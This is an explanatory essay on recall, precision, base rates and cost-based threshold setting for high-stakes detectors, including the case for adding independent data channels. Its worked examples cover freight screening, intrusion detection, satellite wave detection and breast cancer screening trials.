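# Recall, precision and redundant data channels in high-stakes AI detection

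## What recall and precision measure, and why a detector trades one for the other

Recall is the share of relevant items that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Both matter when someone has to search a large stream of material for something rare, such as smuggled goods in freight, threats of violence among millions of messages, tumours in medical scans, or breaches of an agreement. AI systems increasingly make the first pass because there is too much material for people to examine all of it.

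Detection systems work in much the same way across fields. A few of the items that arrive are relevant, meaning that they are of the kind the system exists to find. The system flags some items for a closer look, and a person or a second system reviews each flagged item before anyone opens a container or sends a patient for surgery. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, likewise wrote that the purpose of mass X-ray screening for tuberculosis was to pick people out "as a first step for further examinations".

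A hypothetical service screens 1,000,000 shipments a year, of which 100 are illicit. At its strict setting, the service's only detector catches 70% of the illicit shipments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Each shipment is either illicit or lawful, and the detector either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. At the strict setting, a year's results are roughly as follows.

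| | Illicit | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 5,000 false positives | 5,070 |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 994,900 true negatives | 994,930 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

A false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. The rates are fractions of these counts:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 70 / 100 = 70%
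- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 70 / 5,070 = 1.4%
- false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 5,000 / 999,900 = 0.5%
- base rate = relevant items / all items = 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms, but precision is a share of all flags, while the false-positive rate is a share of all lawful shipments. In this example, the detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of lawful shipments, yet 98.6% of its flags are wrong, so its precision is 1.4%.

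Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is useless here. Lawful shipments outnumber illicit ones by about 10,000 to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector flags lawful ones. At the strict setting it is 99.5%, but a system that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.99%, since it errs only on the 100 illicit shipments. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the general point that when one class is very rare, a classifier that always predicts the other looks excellent.

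Recall on its own is just as easy to satisfy. *Politicians Need to Understand This Computer Science Concept Better* (Jesse Dunietz, Nautilus, 2016) gives the example of letting nobody into the United States, which would achieve perfect recall by keeping out every foreign-born terrorist. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of false alarms that came with it.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

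Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. If every illicit shipment scored higher than every lawful one, a threshold could separate them without error. In practice their scores overlap, because some lawful shipments look odd and some illicit ones look ordinary.

Suppose the lawful scores form a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and the illicit scores form one with a mean of 49.4 and a standard deviation of 6.9. These values are chosen to reproduce the service's detector. A threshold of 45.8 gives the strict setting. Lowering it to 40.5 gives a loose setting, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

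| Threshold | Illicit shipments caught, of 100 | Lawful shipments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 21 | 230 | 8% |
| 45.8 (strict) | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 40.5 (loose) | 90 | 20,000 | 0.45% |
| 35 | 98 | 67,000 | 0.15% |

Catches and false alarms rise together down the table because a lower threshold keeps every flag that the higher one raised and adds more. The number of false alarms per catch also rises. The strict setting raises about 71 false alarms for each illicit shipment it catches. Moving from strict to loose catches 20 more shipments and adds 15,000 false alarms, or 750 for each extra catch. This happens because the strict setting already catches the easy cases, and the remaining illicit shipments have scores similar to those of many lawful ones.

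Lowering a detector's threshold never reduces recall. Precision usually falls as recall rises, but it may not for a particular batch of items. In the "Evaluation" chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen treats the steady decline of the average precision-recall curve as an experimental fact, not as a theorem.

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where the detector flags everything. A detector that guesses at random has a curve along the diagonal between these corners, and a better detector's curve bows further towards the top left. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve without changing the curve.

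Signal detection theory, the statistical theory of telling signals from noise, is useful mainly because it separates the detector's ability from the operator's choice in this way. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysis, illustrates the operator's choice with two naval disasters. In May 1987 the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, operating in the same waters, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the first error had made commanders more prone to false alarms. That is conjecture about these crews, but experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the relative seriousness of the two errors changes. Operators should set the threshold according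 to how serious each error is, because no point on the curve is best without that information.

Recalibrating a detector's scores does not improve the trade-off, as Pollanen (2026) proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict violence by US defendants awaiting trial. Recalibration rescales scores to match observed frequencies, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance. As long as it keeps the items in the same order, each old threshold has a new one that flags exactly the same items, with the same recall and false-positive rate. Improving the trade-off requires a detector that separates positives from negatives better, through a better model or data that the old one lacked.

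### Why precision stays low when relevant items are rare

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of it, equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area for the two bell curves above is 0.99, which is excellent, but more than 98 in 100 of the detector's flags are still wrong at the strict setting.

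Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, accounts for this:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For the strict setting, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.70, or 0.00007. The second term of the denominator is 0.9999 × 0.005, or about 0.005, which is about 71 times as large. False alarms far outnumber correct detections because they come from a population about 10,000 times the size.

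The same rule is easier to use in odds. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how many times more likely the detector is to flag a relevant item than an irrelevant one. Multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. At the strict setting the ratio is 0.70 / 0.005 = 140, so the odds that a shipment is illicit rise from 1 to 9,999 to 140 to 9,999, or about 1 to 71. At the loose setting the ratio is only 45, and the odds rise to about 1 to 222. A flag is therefore informative, but a flagged shipment is still very probably lawful at either setting.

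The same rule gives the likelihood ratio a detector needs for a given precision. Pollanen shows that for precision to reach a target α at base rate π, the ratio must be at least α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio must be at least 9,999 for half the flags to be right. To reach that ratio while keeping its 70% recall, the detector could wrongly flag at most 70 lawful shipments a year, compared with 5,000 at the strict setting. The tools in Pollanen's study need a lower ratio because violent re-arrest before trial is more common, at perhaps 3% of cases. A ratio of about 32 would be enough for half their flags to be right, but published evidence puts current tools between 2 and 6.

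Better recall would raise precision only slightly. If the strict setting caught all 100 illicit shipments with the same 5,000 false alarms, precision would rise from 1.4% to 2%. Halving the false alarms at the original recall would raise it to 2.7%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same asymmetry in computer security. Axelsson imagined an installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, while raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 with perfect recall would lower it to about 2%.

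People reliably overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive result, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, applied to a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

A precision figure can mislead anyone buying or judging a detector. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 primer on diagnostic tests, notes that researchers generally treat recall and the false-positive rate as stable properties of a test, whereas precision varies with the population. A developer who tests the service's detector on equal numbers of illicit and lawful shipments will measure a precision of 99.3% at the strict setting. With 1 illicit shipment in 100 the figure is 59%, and with 1 in 1,000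 it is 12%. All three figures are accurate, but none describes the freight the service will actually screen. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart-rhythm disorder, therefore warns against comparing precision-based scores across datasets with different base rates. It adds that rarity does not cap these scores, because a detector that ranked every relevant item above every irrelevant one would score perfectly at any base rate. But when relevant items are rarer, each remaining error among the irrelevant items lowers precision more.

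McClelland recommends scoring detectors by the area under the curve, which is a fair way to compare two detectors before anyone has settled on a threshold. Pollanen is also right that the area hides how often a flag is correct. To know how far to trust the next flag, a reviewer needs the precision at the chosen threshold and the real base rate.

### Where the terms come from

Three fields arrived at these measures more or less separately, which is why each quantity has several names.

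| Term | Information retrieval | Signal detection | Medical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | recall | hit rate | sensitivity |
| False-positive rate | fallout | false-alarm rate | 1 − specificity |
| Precision | precision | no usual name | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | generality | base rate | prevalence |

"Recall" and "precision" are terms from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a collection. Cleverdon (1974), in *User Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, summed up the field's experience of the trade-off: a searcher can retrieve all the relevant documents or only relevant documents, but not both at once. Signal detection theory grew out of wartime work on spotting aircraft by radar. In medicine, Yerushalmy often gets the credit for defining sensitivity and specificity, although specialists in blood tests had been judging their methods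 in such terms since the early 1900s.

### Two claims about high-stakes detection

People who build high-stakes detectors tend to rely on the claim that these systems should favour recall. On this view, when a miss could be disastrous and a flag leads only to a closer look, the operator should set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. Trevethan (2017) argues in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* that predictive values need not always be high in medical screening. By the same reasoning, a precision of 1.4%, or even 0.45%, is acceptable if reviewers can handle the number of flags.

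The other claim is that independent channels reduce misses. A channel is a data source and its detector, which together can reveal a relevant item without help from the other sources. Channels are independent when a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. Yerushalmy had an early version of the idea. Five experts read the same 1,256 chest films, and one picked out 50 as suspicious while another picked out 100. One reader went through the films twice, and on the first pass he missed 22% of the cases he called positive on the second. Yerushalmy proposed pooling the independent readings, since several readers are much less likely than one to overlook the same case. He also saw that a lesion may leave no visible shadow on the film, in which case all five readers will miss it.

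## Setting the threshold from the cost of a miss and of a false alarm

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a detector gives a shipment a probability p of being illicit. Flagging the shipment wastes a review if it turns out to be lawful, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone lets an illicit shipment through with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

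(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule in a general form and shows that only the relative size of the costs matters. If a miss costs 750 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag every shipment with more than a 1 in 751 chance of being illicit. It can therefore be right to flag a shipment that is almost certainly lawful. Elkan gives the example of a bank declining a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

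The operator has to measure both costs from the same starting point. Elkan found that the cost table in a public dataset on German bank loans did not do this. It assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should carry the same cost. The equivalent mistake with freight would be to count the reviewer's time on lawful shipments but not on illicit ones. The reviewer spends that time either way, so C_FN is the harm a missed shipment does minus the cost of the review that would have caught it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) account for this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, where every flag costs C, every miss causes a loss L, and the best threshold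 is C / L. When L is hundreds of times C, failing to subtract the review cost barely changes the threshold.

### Applying the rule to the shipments

The loose setting catches 20 more shipments than the strict one but raises about 15,000 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss costs more than 750 times as much as a review. At $50 a review, a missed shipment would have to do more than $37,500 of harm. A crate of firearms could easily do that much, unlike a box of untaxed cigarettes.

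An operator who can choose any threshold can do better than either setting. The two bell curves of scores give the probability that a shipment with a given score is illicit, so each cost ratio has its own best threshold.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if the chance of being illicit exceeds | Score threshold | Illicit shipments caught, of 100 | Lawful shipments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
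| 100 | 1 in 101 | 49.1 | 52 | 1,800 |
| 280 | 1 in 281 | 45.8 (strict) | 70 | 5,000 |
| 750 | 1 in 751 | 43.0 | 82 | 10,700 |
| 1,900 | 1 in 1,901 | 40.5 (loose) | 90 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 36.5 | 97 | 49,000 |

At a ratio of 750, the strict and loose settings each produce yearly errors equivalent to 27,500 false alarms. A threshold of 43 lowers that total to about 24,000.

Precision is a poor guide for setting the threshold because it averages over all flags. The loose setting produces about 222 false alarms for each illicit shipment caught, but that average includes the easy cases with high scores. A small change in the threshold adds or removes only shipments that score close to 40.5, and a shipment with exactly that score has only about 1 chance in 1,900 of being illicit. An operator who would accept at most 222 false alarms for each catch should choose a threshold even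 stricter than the strict setting, although the loose setting meets that limit on average.

Nobody knows the cost of a miss exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to set a good threshold. If the operator assumes that a miss costs 750 times as much as a false alarm, and the true ratio is 280 or 1,900, the total cost is only about 15% above the lowest possible. Assuming that the two errors cost the same is far worse, because the rule then requires a probability above one half. No score in the example raises the probability above about 36%, so the service would flag nothing. Flores and colleagues show that judging a detector by its accuracy assumes equal costs. In their AI-assisted survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

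### What the rule assumes

The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning scores that match observed frequencies, but many detectors' scores only look like probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An operator can still use such a detector by finding, from past results, the score at which relevant items become common enough to be worth flagging.

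Calibration also depends on the base rate. Developers often train on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items because relevant ones are scarce. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds form. It divides the detector's odds by the base-rate odds in training and multiplies the result by the base-rate odds in real use. If a detector trained on equal numbers gives a shipment a 99% chance of being illicit, the odds are 99 to 1. Corrected for the service's freight, they are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 chance in 102. For a cost ratio of 750, the right cut-off on the uncorrected scale is 93%. Applying the 1-in-751 threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag more than a third of all lawful freight.

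This correction works only if relevant and irrelevant items each look the same in use as they did in training, and often they do not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, in which the system had no influence on care. Across 9,266 cases, the paper reports a shift in the data large enough that the threshold needed resetting.

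The rule also assumes that costs add up, so that the ten-thousandth false alarm costs the same as the first. This assumption fails if reviewers are overloaded. Flores and colleagues separate decisions that an operator can make one at a time from decisions that share a fixed quota. If reviewers can check only 3,000 shipments, the service should send them the 3,000 with the highest scores, whatever threshold the cost ratio implies. The costs of misses may not add up either, for instance when ten missed parcels hold the parts of one weapon.

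Using a single threshold also means treating every miss as equally costly. In Elkan's example of card payments, the cost of a miss depends on the size of the payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a payment loses the bank the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns it 2% if the payment is genuine. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when the chance exceeds about 4%. A freight service can likewise set a lower threshold for containers large enough to hold something more dangerous.

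### Why the F-beta score is a poor substitute

Many evaluations avoid stating costs by using the F-beta score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A larger β gives recall more weight. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites the formula in a way that exposes the costs inside it:

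1 − F_β = (β² × misses + false alarms) / (β² × relevant items + flags)

The numerator is an ordinary total cost in which a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm. The problem is that the denominator grows with every flag, right or wrong, so if two detectors have the same total cost, the one that flags more items gets the higher F-beta score.

Ferrer's worked examples include three detectors that each make 90 errors on 1,000 items, of which 100 are relevant. The detector with 90 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.69, the one with 45 of each has 0.55, and the one with 90 misses and no false alarms has 0.18. F1 sets β = 1, which is supposed to mean that misses and false alarms are equally bad, so all three detectors should score the same.

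This distortion can lead the freight service to choose the wrong setting. Suppose a miss costs 600 times as much as a false alarm. The errors then cost as much as 23,000 false alarms at the strict setting and 26,000 at the loose one, so strict is better. But with β² = 600, F-beta favours the loose setting, scoring it 0.68 against 0.65 for the strict one. F-beta favours the loose setting once β² passes 475, although that setting has the lower cost only when a miss costs more than 750 times as much as a false alarm.

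In practice, people seldom choose a β nearly that large. Those who want to give recall more weight than precision often use the F2 score, which implies that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm. Daniel Berry (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* that some researchers use β in the formula where others use β², and he suspects that the unsquared version is better.

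Ferrer recommends using the expected cost itself, divided by the lower of the expected costs of two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. A result above 1 means the operator would do better without the detector. At a cost ratio of 750, the strict setting scores 0.37. If a miss cost only 50 times as much as a false alarm, the strict setting would score 1.3, because its errors would cost 6,500 a year and flagging nothing would cost 5,000. This problem would not be visible from the detector's excellent ROC curve alone.

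### The argument for favouring recall

People who favour recall in high-stakes detection usually rely on three premises: a miss does far more harm than a needless review; review corrects false alarms, but nobody rechecks missed items; and misses stay invisible, so the system cannot learn from them.

A miss is often far worse than a review, but setting a threshold requires an estimate of how many times worse, because each further catch adds more false alarms. Lowering the freight threshold from 40.5 to 35 catches 8 more illicit shipments and adds 47,000 false alarms, or about 5,900 per catch. Flagging everything would catch the last 2, but add more than 460,000 false alarms for each. The severity of a miss can therefore justify a low threshold without justifying the lowest possible one. A defender of recall can reply that a ratio in the thousands is plausible when a miss could kill people,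 and that a rough ratio is enough to choose a sensible threshold. I think this reply succeeds, provided that somebody writes the ratio down.

Occasionally misses are easy enough to avoid that the operator can forbid them. *The Online Event-Detection Problem* (Bender, Berry and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms for national-security monitoring of network traffic. Experts describe a rare and dangerous event as a pattern of several pieces, which arrive slowly among a mass of innocent traffic. The first stage may raise some false alarms, and in some versions report slightly late, but it must report every completed pattern. A slower automated stage then discards most of the reports, and analysts see the few that remain. To avoid missing a completed pattern, the first stage must store every partial one. This takes far more memory than sampling the traffic, so the algorithms keep most of the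 storage on cheaper disks. The extra storage is a small burden compared with the harm from a missed event. But the guarantee covers only events that match the experts' pattern, so the system would still miss an attack they did not foresee.

The same design illustrates the premise about review, because the later stage can remove false alarms but cannot repair a miss, since "anything the first filter misses is gone forever". One objection is that reviewers make mistakes too, and Berry concedes that checking a tool's output almost always lowers recall slightly because people reject some of the relevant items. Even so, a careless reviewer may still recognise a relevant item if the first filter passes it on. A more serious objection is that review corrects a false alarm only if it happens before anyone acts on the flag. If somebody acts at once, the false alarm can itself be catastrophic.

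Berry's main argument is that engineers worry too much about low precision because they look at the wrong number. Berry studies tools that search the documents behind safety-critical software, for example to find every link between a requirement and the part of the design that meets it. What matters to the people checking the output is how much of the material they still have to read:

share left to check = base rate × recall / precision

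Berry compares two tools on material in which 1 item in 10 is relevant. A tool with perfect recall and 50% precision leaves 20% of the material to check. A tool with 90% recall and 70% precision leaves 12.9%. The second tool has the better F1 score, 79% against 67%, but it misses a tenth of the relevant items, and Berry would rather check another 7% of the material than miss them.

The formula also gives the lowest precision that the checkers can tolerate. If they are willing to check a fifth of the material, a tool with perfect recall needs a precision of 50% when 1 item in 10 is relevant, but only 5% when 1 in 100 is. At the freight service's loose setting, reviewers would look at only 2% of shipments, even though precision is just 0.45%.

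This argument is good in Berry's own field but weaker for freight. Berry assumes that the task is unavoidable, that people have time to check the output, and that without the tool they would have to search everything by hand. Nobody would otherwise open 1,000,000 shipments, so 20,000 false alarms give the service 20,000 extra jobs, and it makes little sense to call them a 98% saving. Berry sets similar limits, excluding tasks that people can skip and tools such as search engines, whose users leave if too many results are irrelevant.

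The remaining premise, that misses stay invisible, is too strong as a general claim. Some misses come to light by themselves, as when a doctor diagnoses a cancer a year after a clear scan, and operators can look for others by checking a random sample of unflagged items. Missed shipments are harder to find, because smugglers do not report the ones that get through, and at the strict setting a random sample of 10,000 unflagged shipments would probably contain none of the 30 illicit ones. Reviewers label every flag they check, so even a false alarm gives the developer a training example, but an undiscovered miss produces no label, and the operator may go on believing that the detector works well. Lowering the threshold reveals only the misses that scored just below the old one. A shipment that the detector scores as ordinary will stay hidden at any threshold that produces few enough flags for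 the service to review.

### When someone gets another chance to catch a miss

The developers of the Internal Waves Service first favoured recall for much the same reason, but later changed their minds. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which looks for waves that travel inside the ocean and leave bands of rough and smooth water on the surface. Its detector screens radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, and experts confirm or reject the images it flags. About 1 image in 20 contains such a wave.

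At first the service had few confirmed waves, and every miss deprived it of a training example, so its makers set a low threshold. In the images that experts had checked, the detector caught 96% of the waves, but only 19% of its flags were right. Once the service had plenty of examples, the experts' time became the scarce resource, and the makers put precision first. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 and lowered recall to 82%. These figures imply that the detector missed about 930 more waves and avoided about 22 false alarms for each additional miss. The change was worth making if missing a wave does less harm than 22 wasted reviews.

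A missed wave is probably less harmful than that, because the service gets more chances. The satellites return to the same place every 12 days, and each improved detector searches the whole archive again. A later image may show a different wave, which hardly matters to people mapping where and how often waves occur, but would matter a great deal if the missed item were a bomb.

Pinelo and colleagues still want recall to stay above 80%, because another pass recovers only the misses that were partly due to chance. At 80% recall, their new detector missed 173 waves in the development data, and every type of detector they tried missed the same 34. Neither another pass nor a modest change in the threshold would help with images like those.

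The service switched from favouring recall to favouring precision because of changes in the value of one more example and in the shortage of expert time. The low stakes of detecting ocean waves don't explain the switch, since they were just as low when the service favoured recall.

The same calculation can favour precision even when the stakes are high. Suppose a missed shipment does harm equal to the cost of 2,000 reviews. This is well above the break-even of 750, so the loose setting is better. If customs officers at the destination catch 80% of the missed shipments before they do any harm, the average harm from a miss falls to the cost of 400 reviews, and the strict setting is better. The strict setting is also better if there is no later inspection but each false alarm delays a cargo and so costs five times as much as the review alone. The operator therefore needs to know whether a miss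 is recoverable and what a false alarm costs, as well as how dangerous the contraband is. A second inspection makes a miss recoverable only if it can catch what the detector missed, and officers who rely on the same scan may well miss the same shipments.

### A better detector can reduce misses without more false alarms

The trade-off between recall and precision applies only while the detector stays the same. Pinelo and colleagues reached 46% precision at 82% recall by moving the threshold. They then trained on a wider variety of wave-free images, doubled the width of the network, and changed how it combines evidence from different parts of an image. On a sealed test set, the new detector had 93% precision at 83% recall. The two tests used different images, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but no threshold brought the old detector close to this performance.

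The new detector performed worse in live use in July and August 2026. Among the images that experts checked, its precision was 79%. Its recall was 67%, well below the 80% its makers wanted. This was partly because the new images were harder to tell apart, a problem that resetting the threshold cannot fix.

The best evidence that AI can improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms in a high-stakes setting comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each one. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 to the AI group and 52,872 to the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer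 Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI system sorted the examinations for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

Screening had a sensitivity, or recall, of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lowering the threshold alone would have raised both figures, so the AI-supported process was better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

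The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is the trial's closest measure of harmful misses. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard reading by more than a preset margin, which is a weaker result than showing that it prevents interval cancers.

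Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. It rose mainly because AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while reducing interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without preventing a harmful miss. The position paper takes a more favourable view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

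## Adding data channels and choosing how to combine them

The Swedish trial improved the reading of one source of data. A service can also reduce misses by adding another source, even one no better than the first. Suppose the freight service's existing channel is an X-ray scanner with recall r₁, and it adds a check of shipping records with recall r₂. The scanner misses a share 1 − r₁ of the illicit shipments. If the channels are independent, the records check misses the same share of these as of illicit shipments in general, so (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) get past both. Each further independent channel shrinks the remainder again:

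chance that all n channels miss = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Under the any-channel rule, which flags an item if at least one channel flags it, recall is one minus the product of the channels' miss rates. Three channels at the strict setting each miss 30% of illicit shipments, so all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, and the service catches about 97 of 100. Adding even two poor channels, with recalls of 50% and 30%, to one strict channel would raise recall from 70% to 89.5%, about the same as the loose setting. These figures assume that the channels' misses are independent, which the service has to check.

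### Blind spots and second chances

A channel can miss a shipment because its data contain no sign of the illicit goods, or because it fails to detect signs that are there. Suppose that 20 of the 100 illicit shipments hold goods that look lawful on any X-ray, such as counterfeit medicines packed like real ones. The scanner's recall of 70% then means that it catches 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. It could have caught only 10 of the 30 shipments it missed.

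If the errors on visible goods are random, scanning everything again with a similar machine catches about 9 of those 10, but no number of X-rays will bring the total above 80. An independent records check with 70% recall catches 21 of the 30 misses, including 14 of the 20 that no X-ray can reveal. Its recall is no higher than the scanner's, but it adds more than twice as many catches as a second scanner would.

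Nuclear monitoring has a similar problem with blind spots. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says physical measurements characterise known weapons work well but have too little coverage to find small, early efforts. It therefore launched the ADAPD project with four other US laboratories in 2018 to add indirect signs, including the business and human activity that supports work such as separating uranium isotopes. This is a reasonable way to choose channels, but the laboratory describes a plan and reports no measured gain in recall.

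### What extra channels cost in false alarms

A lawful shipment avoids a flag under the any-channel rule only if every channel passes it. If the channels have false-positive rates f₁ to fₙ and their false alarms are independent too, then

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

When the separate false-alarm rates are small, the combined rate is nearly their sum. Three strict channels give 1 − 0.995³ = 1.49%, or about 15,000 lawful shipments a year. The sum is also an upper limit, because three channels that each flag 5,000 lawful shipments cannot flag more than 15,000 in total. Related errors can reduce or erase the gain in recall, but they cannot raise false alarms above this limit.

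Three strict channels catch 97 illicit shipments and raise 15,000 false alarms, while one loose channel catches 90 and raises 20,000. Adding channels works better than lowering the threshold because the chance that every channel misses a shipment is the product of their individual miss rates, while their false alarms only add up.

The operator can also use the extra channels to keep false alarms down. With all three thresholds raised to 49.4, each channel alone catches only half of the illicit shipments, but together they catch 87 or 88, with about 4,900 false alarms. By comparison, one strict channel catches only 70 and raises slightly more false alarms. An operator who adds channels should therefore reconsider the old thresholds, which may now be too low.

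The benefit of each extra channel falls quickly. The table shows what happens if the service keeps adding independent channels at the strict setting.

| Channels | Illicit shipments caught, of 100 | Lawful shipments flagged | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5,000 | 71 |
| 2 | 91 | 10,000 | 237 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 14,900 | 786 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 19,800 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 24,700 | 8,600 |

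A new channel helps only by catching illicit shipments that all the others missed, but it still adds nearly 5,000 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 750 false alarms, the second channel is clearly worth adding at these thresholds, but the third is not quite worth it, even before counting the cost of running it. The last rows are also the least reliable, because if just 1 illicit shipment in 100 is invisible to every channel, recall cannot exceed 99%.

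### Extra scans for women with dense breasts

Breast screening provides a measured example of the any-channel rule. Dense breast tissue and small tumours both look white on a mammogram, so tumours are hard to see in dense breasts. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography* found that, in a UK cohort, mammograms caught only 51.3% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, who made up about a tenth of those screened.

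The BRAID trial tested whether another kind of scan would find cancers that mammograms miss. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, The Lancet, 2025) reports its interim results. The trial randomly assigned 9,361 women aged 50 to 70 at ten UK sites to one of three extra scans or to standard care. All had dense breasts and a clear mammogram, so any cancer an extra scan found was one the mammogram had missed.

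| Extra scan | Women scanned | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans | Invasive cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated MRI | 2,130 | 37 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography | 2,035 | 39 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| Automated ultrasound | 2,141 | 9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Mammograms find about 8 cancers per 1,000 women with dense breasts, according to the University of Cambridge, so adding either of the better scans would more than triple the number found. Scanning only women with clear mammograms flags the same women as giving everyone both tests and following up a positive result on either, but it avoids a second scan for women the mammogram has already flagged.

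The number of extra cancers found depended heavily on which channel was added. MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography both use an injected agent that makes blood vessels easier to see, so they can reveal tumours that dense tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram. This suggests that much of the gain came from finding tumours that the first mammogram could not show, although BRAID did not repeat ordinary mammograms to measure how many cancers a second look would find. Ultrasound also works differently from an X-ray, but it found only about a quarter as many cancers, so a channel based on a different physical principle will not necessarily reveal what the old one missed.

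The trebling probably overstates the lasting gain, because the first round of a new test finds cancers that have built up over years. The Dutch DENSE trial offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and normal mammograms. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that MRI found 16.5 extra cancers per 1,000 examinations in the first round and 5.8 in the second.

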